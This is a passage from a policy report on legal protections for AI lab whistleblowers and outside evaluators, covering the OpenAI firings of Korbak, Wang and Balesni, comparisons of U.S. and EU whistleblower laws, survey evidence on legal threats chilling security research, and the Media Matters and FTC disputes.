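The rule protects only communication with the SEC. It would not have helped Kokotajlo criticize OpenAI's safety work in public, and it does not stop a company from enforcing an NDA against an employee who talks to an evaluator. Arnold & Porter advises employers to let employees report possible violations to government agencies and to require written consent for other disclosures. A developer could follow that advice and still forbid employees to contact safety groups without approval.

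### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In an earlier dispute over sharing information with outsiders, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said the leak was a document on safety and security preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing sensitive details. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his departure. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner's version might be incomplete.

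The fall 2026 dispute was closer to evaluators' work. Around October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. At least some of the information at the center of OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites.

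On October 8, the researchers posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation, said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

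OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not specify what they had shared. The researchers feared that the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers sent, who received it, and what OpenAI had authorized. A diagram of OpenAI's servers could help an attacker, and the company could reasonably discipline someone who sent one without permission. But the same charge could describe an employee who frankly answered an invited investigator's question.

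Existing law protects California employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press, in the view of Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there "probably shouldn't be" such protection. He commented before the researchers had spoken publicly, and did not conclude that the firings were right. Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from the company.

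Bullock's reading of California law is sound, and Korbak's defense does not change that. If OpenAI had authorized Korbak to talk to METR, he was doing his job, but whistleblower law does not protect employees from a boss who dislikes how they do their job. The three would have a better claim if they had earlier reported a qualifying danger inside OpenAI and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

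It can be hard to show that an employee was fired for raising a concern. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Some laws make such cases easier for the employee. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the firing, and the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that this does not require proof of retaliatory intent. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

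### How the main laws and bills compare

California, New York and the EU already have laws that cover some AI insiders, and Congress has considered several proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who may report | About what | To whom | Remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Injunction and legal fees, among others | In force since January 2026 |
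| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and some independent contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages | In force; broadened in 2022 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Introduced in May 2025; still a bill in August 2026 |
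| 2026 defense bill amendment | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026; not yet law in August |
| Great American AI Act | AI workers | Concerns that meet a reasonable-belief standard | People inside and outside the company | Limits on forced arbitration | Draft in August 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, the self-employed, contractors' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Compensation and interim relief; the employer has to justify the punishment | In force through national laws; covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

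SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protections also exclude contractors and most of a developer's own staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law does forbid developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

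Suppose an engineer on a San Francisco developer's safety team finds that the company monitors 60% of what its AI agents do, although it claims 95% in its published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 would very likely protect the engineer for reporting this to the attorney general, because the law prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not protect a colleague in sales who made the same report, but California's general whistleblower law could, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation.

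If the company had never published a figure, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the monitoring gap created a danger on the scale SB 53 requires. The colleague in sales might have nothing illegal to report. In New York, either could rely on a substantial and specific danger to public safety without predicting 50 casualties. If they sent their evidence only to METR, neither state's law would protect them.

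The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would close the gap in which subjects a protected report can cover. It would also have fit Kokotajlo's case, because it covers former employees, forbids retaliation through "post-employment" terms, and prevents contracts from waiving the rights it creates. Under the bill, a developer could not lawfully cancel a former employee's equity over a protected report. LawAI, where Bullock works, judged the bill favorably, mainly because it protects disclosures about dangers to public safety.

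Sayidali and colleagues call the defense bill amendment the strongest of the federal proposals. They credit it with adding contractors, but Grassley's original text already covers independent contractors. The amendment's real advantage is that it is attached to a defense bill, which Congress has to pass every year. Sayidali and colleagues think the Great American AI Act meets good standards only "to an extent."

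None of the federal proposals clearly protects a report to a private evaluator. Grassley's bill protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who the insider reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct. An evaluator invited by the developer to investigate might fit those words, but a court could easily decide that an independent body does not work for the company it is examining.

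### When Europeans may go public

The AI Act extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, effective August 2, 2026. This solves much of the problem of which subjects are covered, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee in Dublin who sees a developer neglect that duty can report it directly to the authorities as a breach of law. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025.

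An insider can also tell the public and keep the directive's protection in either of two situations:

- **The authorities have not acted.** The insider reported to the authorities, with or without reporting inside the company first, and saw no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months.
- **Waiting would be dangerous or pointless.** The insider has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Alternatively, reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

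An insider who meets these conditions is generally not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Under these rules, Tides and Neumann could have reported to the SEC's equivalent, waited three months and then called the reporter.

The directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain. An insider could therefore be protected for posting evidence online but not for sending it confidentially to an evaluator such as METR, even though the private message would usually do the company less harm. However, the directive lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint an evaluator to run it, and the developer's employees could then report to the evaluator with full protection.

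British law is more flexible about who can receive a disclosure. Workers can report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. They may tell people other than their employer and the official regulators if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and have a good reason, such as an earlier report that the employer ignored. An employment tribunal then decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, partly by considering who received it. A worker who sent a short technical summary to an expert evaluator would have a better argument than one who gave a newspaper 76,000 documents.

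### Should the law protect reports to evaluators?

The main argument for protecting insiders' reports to outside evaluators is that evaluators can understand them. Few lawyers and investigators in an attorney general's office can tell from a training log whether a monitoring system works. A good evaluator could often do so in days, and could also dismiss a false alarm before it publicly damaged the company.

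Insiders can also tell an evaluator what to ask for when the developer controls the evidence. An OpenAI employee could have told METR's investigators on the first day which transcripts to request. If employees fear being fired for this, the evaluator and everyone who relies on its report get a less accurate picture.

There are also serious reasons for confidentiality. A description of a developer's servers could help criminals or a foreign government steal its models, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to protect such a document as well as a large company would. Evaluators also work with competing developers, and even an honest evaluator might struggle to forget one company's methods while advising another. Government officials have legal duties of secrecy and can demand further evidence from the company, whereas a private group may have neither those duties nor that power.

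A general right to send confidential information to any organization that works on AI safety could leave outsiders knowing less than they do now, because developers might respond by telling their staff less or by keeping evaluators out. This is the best reason to accept Bullock's doubts about such a right.

These objections are much weaker for an accredited evaluator with which the developer already has an agreement. The developer has then accepted that evaluator's security and its promise of secrecy. A law could protect employees who give it information under conditions such as these:

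1. The information bears on a serious danger, or shows that the developer misled the evaluator.
2. The employee shares no more than the evaluator needs, and never shares passwords or the files that contain the model itself.
3. The evaluator keeps the material confidential, checks the claim, and takes it to the developer and, if the danger is real, to the regulator.
4. The developer may not punish the employee or sue over the disclosure, but it keeps its trade secret rights against everyone else.

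The government would have to decide which evaluators to accredit, because developers might accredit only lenient ones. It would also have to withdraw accreditation from any evaluator that leaked. An insider at a company without an evaluation agreement would still have to go to a regulator, which could hire an accredited evaluator to examine the evidence. That route is slower, but current laws protect the insider's report to the regulator if they cover its subject.

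Developers could protect these employees without waiting for a law. They could state in an evaluation agreement that employees may answer the evaluator's questions and volunteer relevant evidence. They could also list the few kinds of material that need approval first and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules. Such a clause would at least have given OpenAI and Korbak a written standard for judging how he communicated with METR.

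## Does the threat of legal action change what testers do?

Fear of legal action changes what some testers do. Security researchers have reported dropping projects and keeping findings to themselves because they feared being sued or prosecuted. Others carried on even after a company threatened them. The available surveys are too small and self-selected to show how much testing the public has lost, and there is even less evidence about AI evaluators. In several recent disputes, critics of technology companies had to spend time and money on a legal response long before any court decided who was right.

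### What security researchers report

In 2016 a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed 414 security researchers from 51 countries. It asked what made them hesitate to report a flaw, and let them choose several reasons. The most common, chosen by 60%, was concern about being threatened with legal action.

The NTIA working group's report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, summarizes this as a reason researchers "might not work with a vendor." That wording is stronger than the survey question, which was only about hesitation. 92% of the researchers generally coordinated with the vendor or a third party, and 4% typically told nobody. The report concludes that fear of legal action is "not a barrier per se" but may change how people disclose flaws. The working group recruited respondents through the press, social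 media and personal contacts, so it expected them to have more experience of disclosure than most researchers.

A year later, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues) also tested how companies behave. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 consumer technology companies for permission to test a product. After the team excluded requests that might never have arrived and exchanges it had ended itself, 53 results remained. Companies gave permission to the academics in 13 of 33 cases and to the independent researchers in 2 of 20.

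Only two of those 15 permissions came without conditions, and four of the companies wanted editorial control over the report. One company that refused said it would not "waive the rights afforded to Company" under the copyright statute. The gap between academics and independents is unlikely to be due to chance, but with two people in each group, it could partly reflect their individual reputations. Three other researchers agreed to take part in the study and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies.

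For the second part of the study, the team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to complete a survey, and 110 gave usable answers:

- **Avoided targets.** Just over 38% agreed that concern about legal challenges had led them not to study a particular target.
- **Changed projects.** About half had feared legal action. Of those, 53% had dropped or changed a project because of it, which is roughly a quarter of all respondents.
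- **Threats and lawsuits.** 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court.

The survey's question about legal concerns was hidden among four others about obstacles such as lack of time or computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles, which makes it less likely that they were complaining about everything. But some answers were inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target.

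The low response rate is a bigger problem. If nobody outside the final sample had ever received a threat, the true share among the people invited would be under 2%, not 22%. That is very unlikely, but the survey does not show where the true share falls between those figures.

In written answers, some respondents described work that the public never saw. One destroyed their notes "and did something else," and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Others published anonymously or gave their data to a journalist. A few instead published because a company had tried to scare them.

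The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026), also found that 63% of respondents who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Some who did retract were following an employer's decision. Of all those threatened, 73% consulted a lawyer. The survey collected answers from 90 security researchers and 22 journalists over four weeks, and about half of each group had received a legal threat.

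In the same survey, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, but the figure includes fear of threats from criminals. Some of these respondents had never received a threat. The share of researchers threatened was more than twice as high as in 2017, but this does not show that companies have become more aggressive, because Dissent Doe and Whittaker advertised a survey about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them.

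### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of how legal pressure works. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States, who described 130 projects and incidents, and eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. They chose researchers who had already faced legal risk, so the study cannot show how common that risk is.

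*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that these researchers mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, including the hacking and copyright statutes and defamation. Many tests may breach a company's terms of service, and the company can threaten to sue over that without persuading a prosecutor. Threats disrupted research even when they had a weak legal basis and the company never followed through.

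Some researchers found flaws and then kept them secret, which leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researcher a target. *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, reports that three people described offers of "life-changing money" for their collections of flaws and their silence. One of them seriously considered the offer but said they had refused it.

Researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. This can be consistent with the 2017 finding that companies treated academics better, because a company may be friendlier to a professor while the professor's university is less willing than an industry employer to fight if the company sues. One participant warned that a university's lawyers are there to protect the university, not the researcher.

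### Have legal reforms made a difference?

None of these studies compared the same researchers before and after a change in the law, so they do not show whether the copyright exemption, the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy or anti-SLAPP laws led to more testing. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) judge that the older risks under hacking, copyright and contract law are better understood and "in some respects considerably improved," but they are assessing the law rather than testers' behavior.

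Some of the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed said the copyright exemption did not fully remove their concerns, and others doubted that improvements based on nonbinding guidance would last. Neither reform addresses breach of contract, the risk the researchers mentioned most. Better copyright and prosecution rules could therefore work as intended and still leave many researchers worried.

A study could measure the effect of an anti-SLAPP law by following researchers in a state that adopts one and in a similar state that does not. Counting the tests that nobody ran would be harder, because researchers drop ideas for several reasons at once and rarely record them. Surveys are also less likely to reach researchers who left the field because of a threat, so they could understate the effect.

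An AI evaluation organization could collect better evidence on its own by recording every test it considers and why it drops any of them. If it dropped 10 of 50 proposed tests because of a developer's terms, that would be more informative than asking staff whether they fear legal action.

### Much weaker evidence on AI testing

The 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that researchers who are unsure of the law or afraid of losing an account might delay a project until someone else has tried something similar, or share findings only with close contacts. They might also choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. Longpre and his co-authors drew these observations from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Those discussions are useful for deciding what to ask in a survey, but they do not show how many researchers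 behave this way.

The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a filing to the Copyright Office, cites the 2024 open letter for a safe harbor as evidence of a broad chilling effect. The letter shows wide concern, but people could sign it without having abandoned a test. The filing's best evidence comes from the team that actually cut back its jailbreak tests of Baidu's chatbot and recorded the reason at the time, though the researchers feared losing access rather than being sued.

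Later publications mostly repeat the concern without measuring it. The 2025 California frontier policy report by Bommasani and colleagues relies on the open letter and earlier papers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that some AI researchers had been told to redact parts of their findings. Charnock and colleagues plausibly predict that legal risk could lead even invited evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. The pressure that the investigators at OpenAI admitted to in 2026 came from concern about future invitations, not lawsuits.

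The evidence from security research probably applies in part to AI evaluators, since both groups test other companies' products and often breach those companies' terms. But AI evaluators have more to fear than security researchers do from losing an account, and less from copyright law. A survey of AI evaluators should therefore ask about account loss and lawsuits separately, because a promise not to sue would remove only the fear of lawsuits.

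### X's suit against Media Matters

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit media watchdog, reported in 2023 that ads for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Elon Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit," and X sued for business disparagement in a federal court in Texas. X accused Media Matters of engineering the pairings, much as Suzuki had accused Consumers Union of engineering a rollover.

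In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit. Fortune (2024) reports that he let it proceed in Texas because Media Matters had targeted companies based there, such as AT&T. Under that reasoning, an evaluator who reports on a product with customers or advertisers across the country could face a suit in a distant state.

Media Matters had already laid off staff because of Musk's litigation when a judge let X's lawsuit proceed, according to Robertson's *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that with this ruling Musk had effectively won, whatever the final verdict. That goes too far, because a verdict for Media Matters would still matter to other critics, even though it could not undo the layoffs.

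In July 2025 an appeals court ordered O'Connor's court to reconsider whether the case belonged in California (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). On April 23, 2026, more than two years after X sued, the case was still in Texas and the two sides were still exchanging documents. That day a judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

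The location matters because federal courts in Texas do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, so Media Matters could not use it to seek early dismissal. Federal courts in California do apply that state's law, and X's contract suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate ended in the trial court there after about eight months. The two suits made different claims, so location does not explain the whole difference.

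### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before the agency has accused anyone of breaking the law. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the agency wanted budgets, communications with a range of other groups, every study of advertising on digital platforms, and "all data sets and code" needed to replicate those studies. A similar demand to an AI evaluator could cover its private test questions and its correspondence with insiders.

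The FTC said it was investigating possible collusion in the advertising industry. Media Matters called the demand retaliation and sued in June. In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction blocking the demand while the case continues. She found that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus," and in October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation says it is "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block such a demand before the agency tries to enforce it. Other organizations therefore cannot count on the same result. Their chances may have improved in spring 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center in a dispute over a subpoena. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that Media Matters argued the ruling supported early challenges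 like its own.

The dispute ended in May 2026. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC withdrew the demand, promised never to issue a substantially similar one and confirmed that the group was not the target of any investigation. The result was excellent for Media Matters, but getting it took almost a year, a lawsuit, an appeal and a large legal team.

The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri had also opened investigations into Media Matters, and federal courts in Washington preliminarily blocked both, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In January 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked the FTC to withdraw a demand the agency had sent it (Law360's *MEDIA MATTERS FOR AMERICA v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*). Organizations that publish ratings therefore have reason to prepare for government demands as well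 as company lawsuits.

### OpenAI's subpoenas and a visa ban

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics in its court battle with Musk, though it did not sue them. A subpoena can require people who are not part of a lawsuit to hand over documents. One recipient was Encode, a group that had supported California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

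Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk was involved with Encode. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding from Musk because Encode had chosen to enter the dispute, but that reason is much weaker for messages about a state safety bill. Calvin said in October 2025 that Encode had objected to handing over the messages and that OpenAI had never replied.

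Such a subpoena is dangerous to an AI evaluator mainly because it may expose sources. An employee who has privately warned an evaluator about a safety problem could lose their job if the developer obtains the messages. The evaluator can ask a court to narrow the request, but employees may stop writing to the evaluator as soon as they hear about the subpoena.

Governments can also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also tests chatbots. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued to prevent his removal. Within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

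Such a temporary order protects a person only while the court considers the case. Ahmed could at least argue that the government had violated the First Amendment, an argument that would not have helped him against a private company. Researchers outside the United States who need a visa to attend a conference or visit a developer are in a weaker position, because courts usually give the government wide discretion over whom to admit.

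### Which protections reduce the cost of a defense?

| Protection | Effect on the cost of a defense | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual malice rule | Limited; it can end a case before trial, but often only after the exchange of documents | The tester usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins |
| Anti-SLAPP law | Strong; it allows an early ruling and often repayment of fees | Unavailable in some states and federal courts, and no help against a federal investigation |
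| Copyright exemption for security research | Limited; the tester may still have to prove that the work qualified | Does not cover contract or hacking claims |
| 2022 charging policy | Can prevent a federal prosecution from starting | Does not stop private lawsuits |
| Developer's promise not to sue | Strong if the developer keeps it | Does not bind other companies or the government |
| Indemnity or insurance | Strong if it pays legal bills as they arrive | Depends on the contract and its limits |
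| Order against government retaliation | Can stop a demand early | The tester has to sue first |

Repayment of legal fees comes late, as it did in the Sharper Image case, and a small evaluator might run out of money first. An insurer or shared defense fund that pays legal bills each month would therefore do more to keep the evaluator operating than a larger repayment two years later.

Early legal advice can be much cheaper. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often withdrew a threat as soon as the researcher's lawyer replied. Such a reply could help with the more common problem of a threatening letter that the company has no serious plan to act on, though it would not have stopped X or the FTC.
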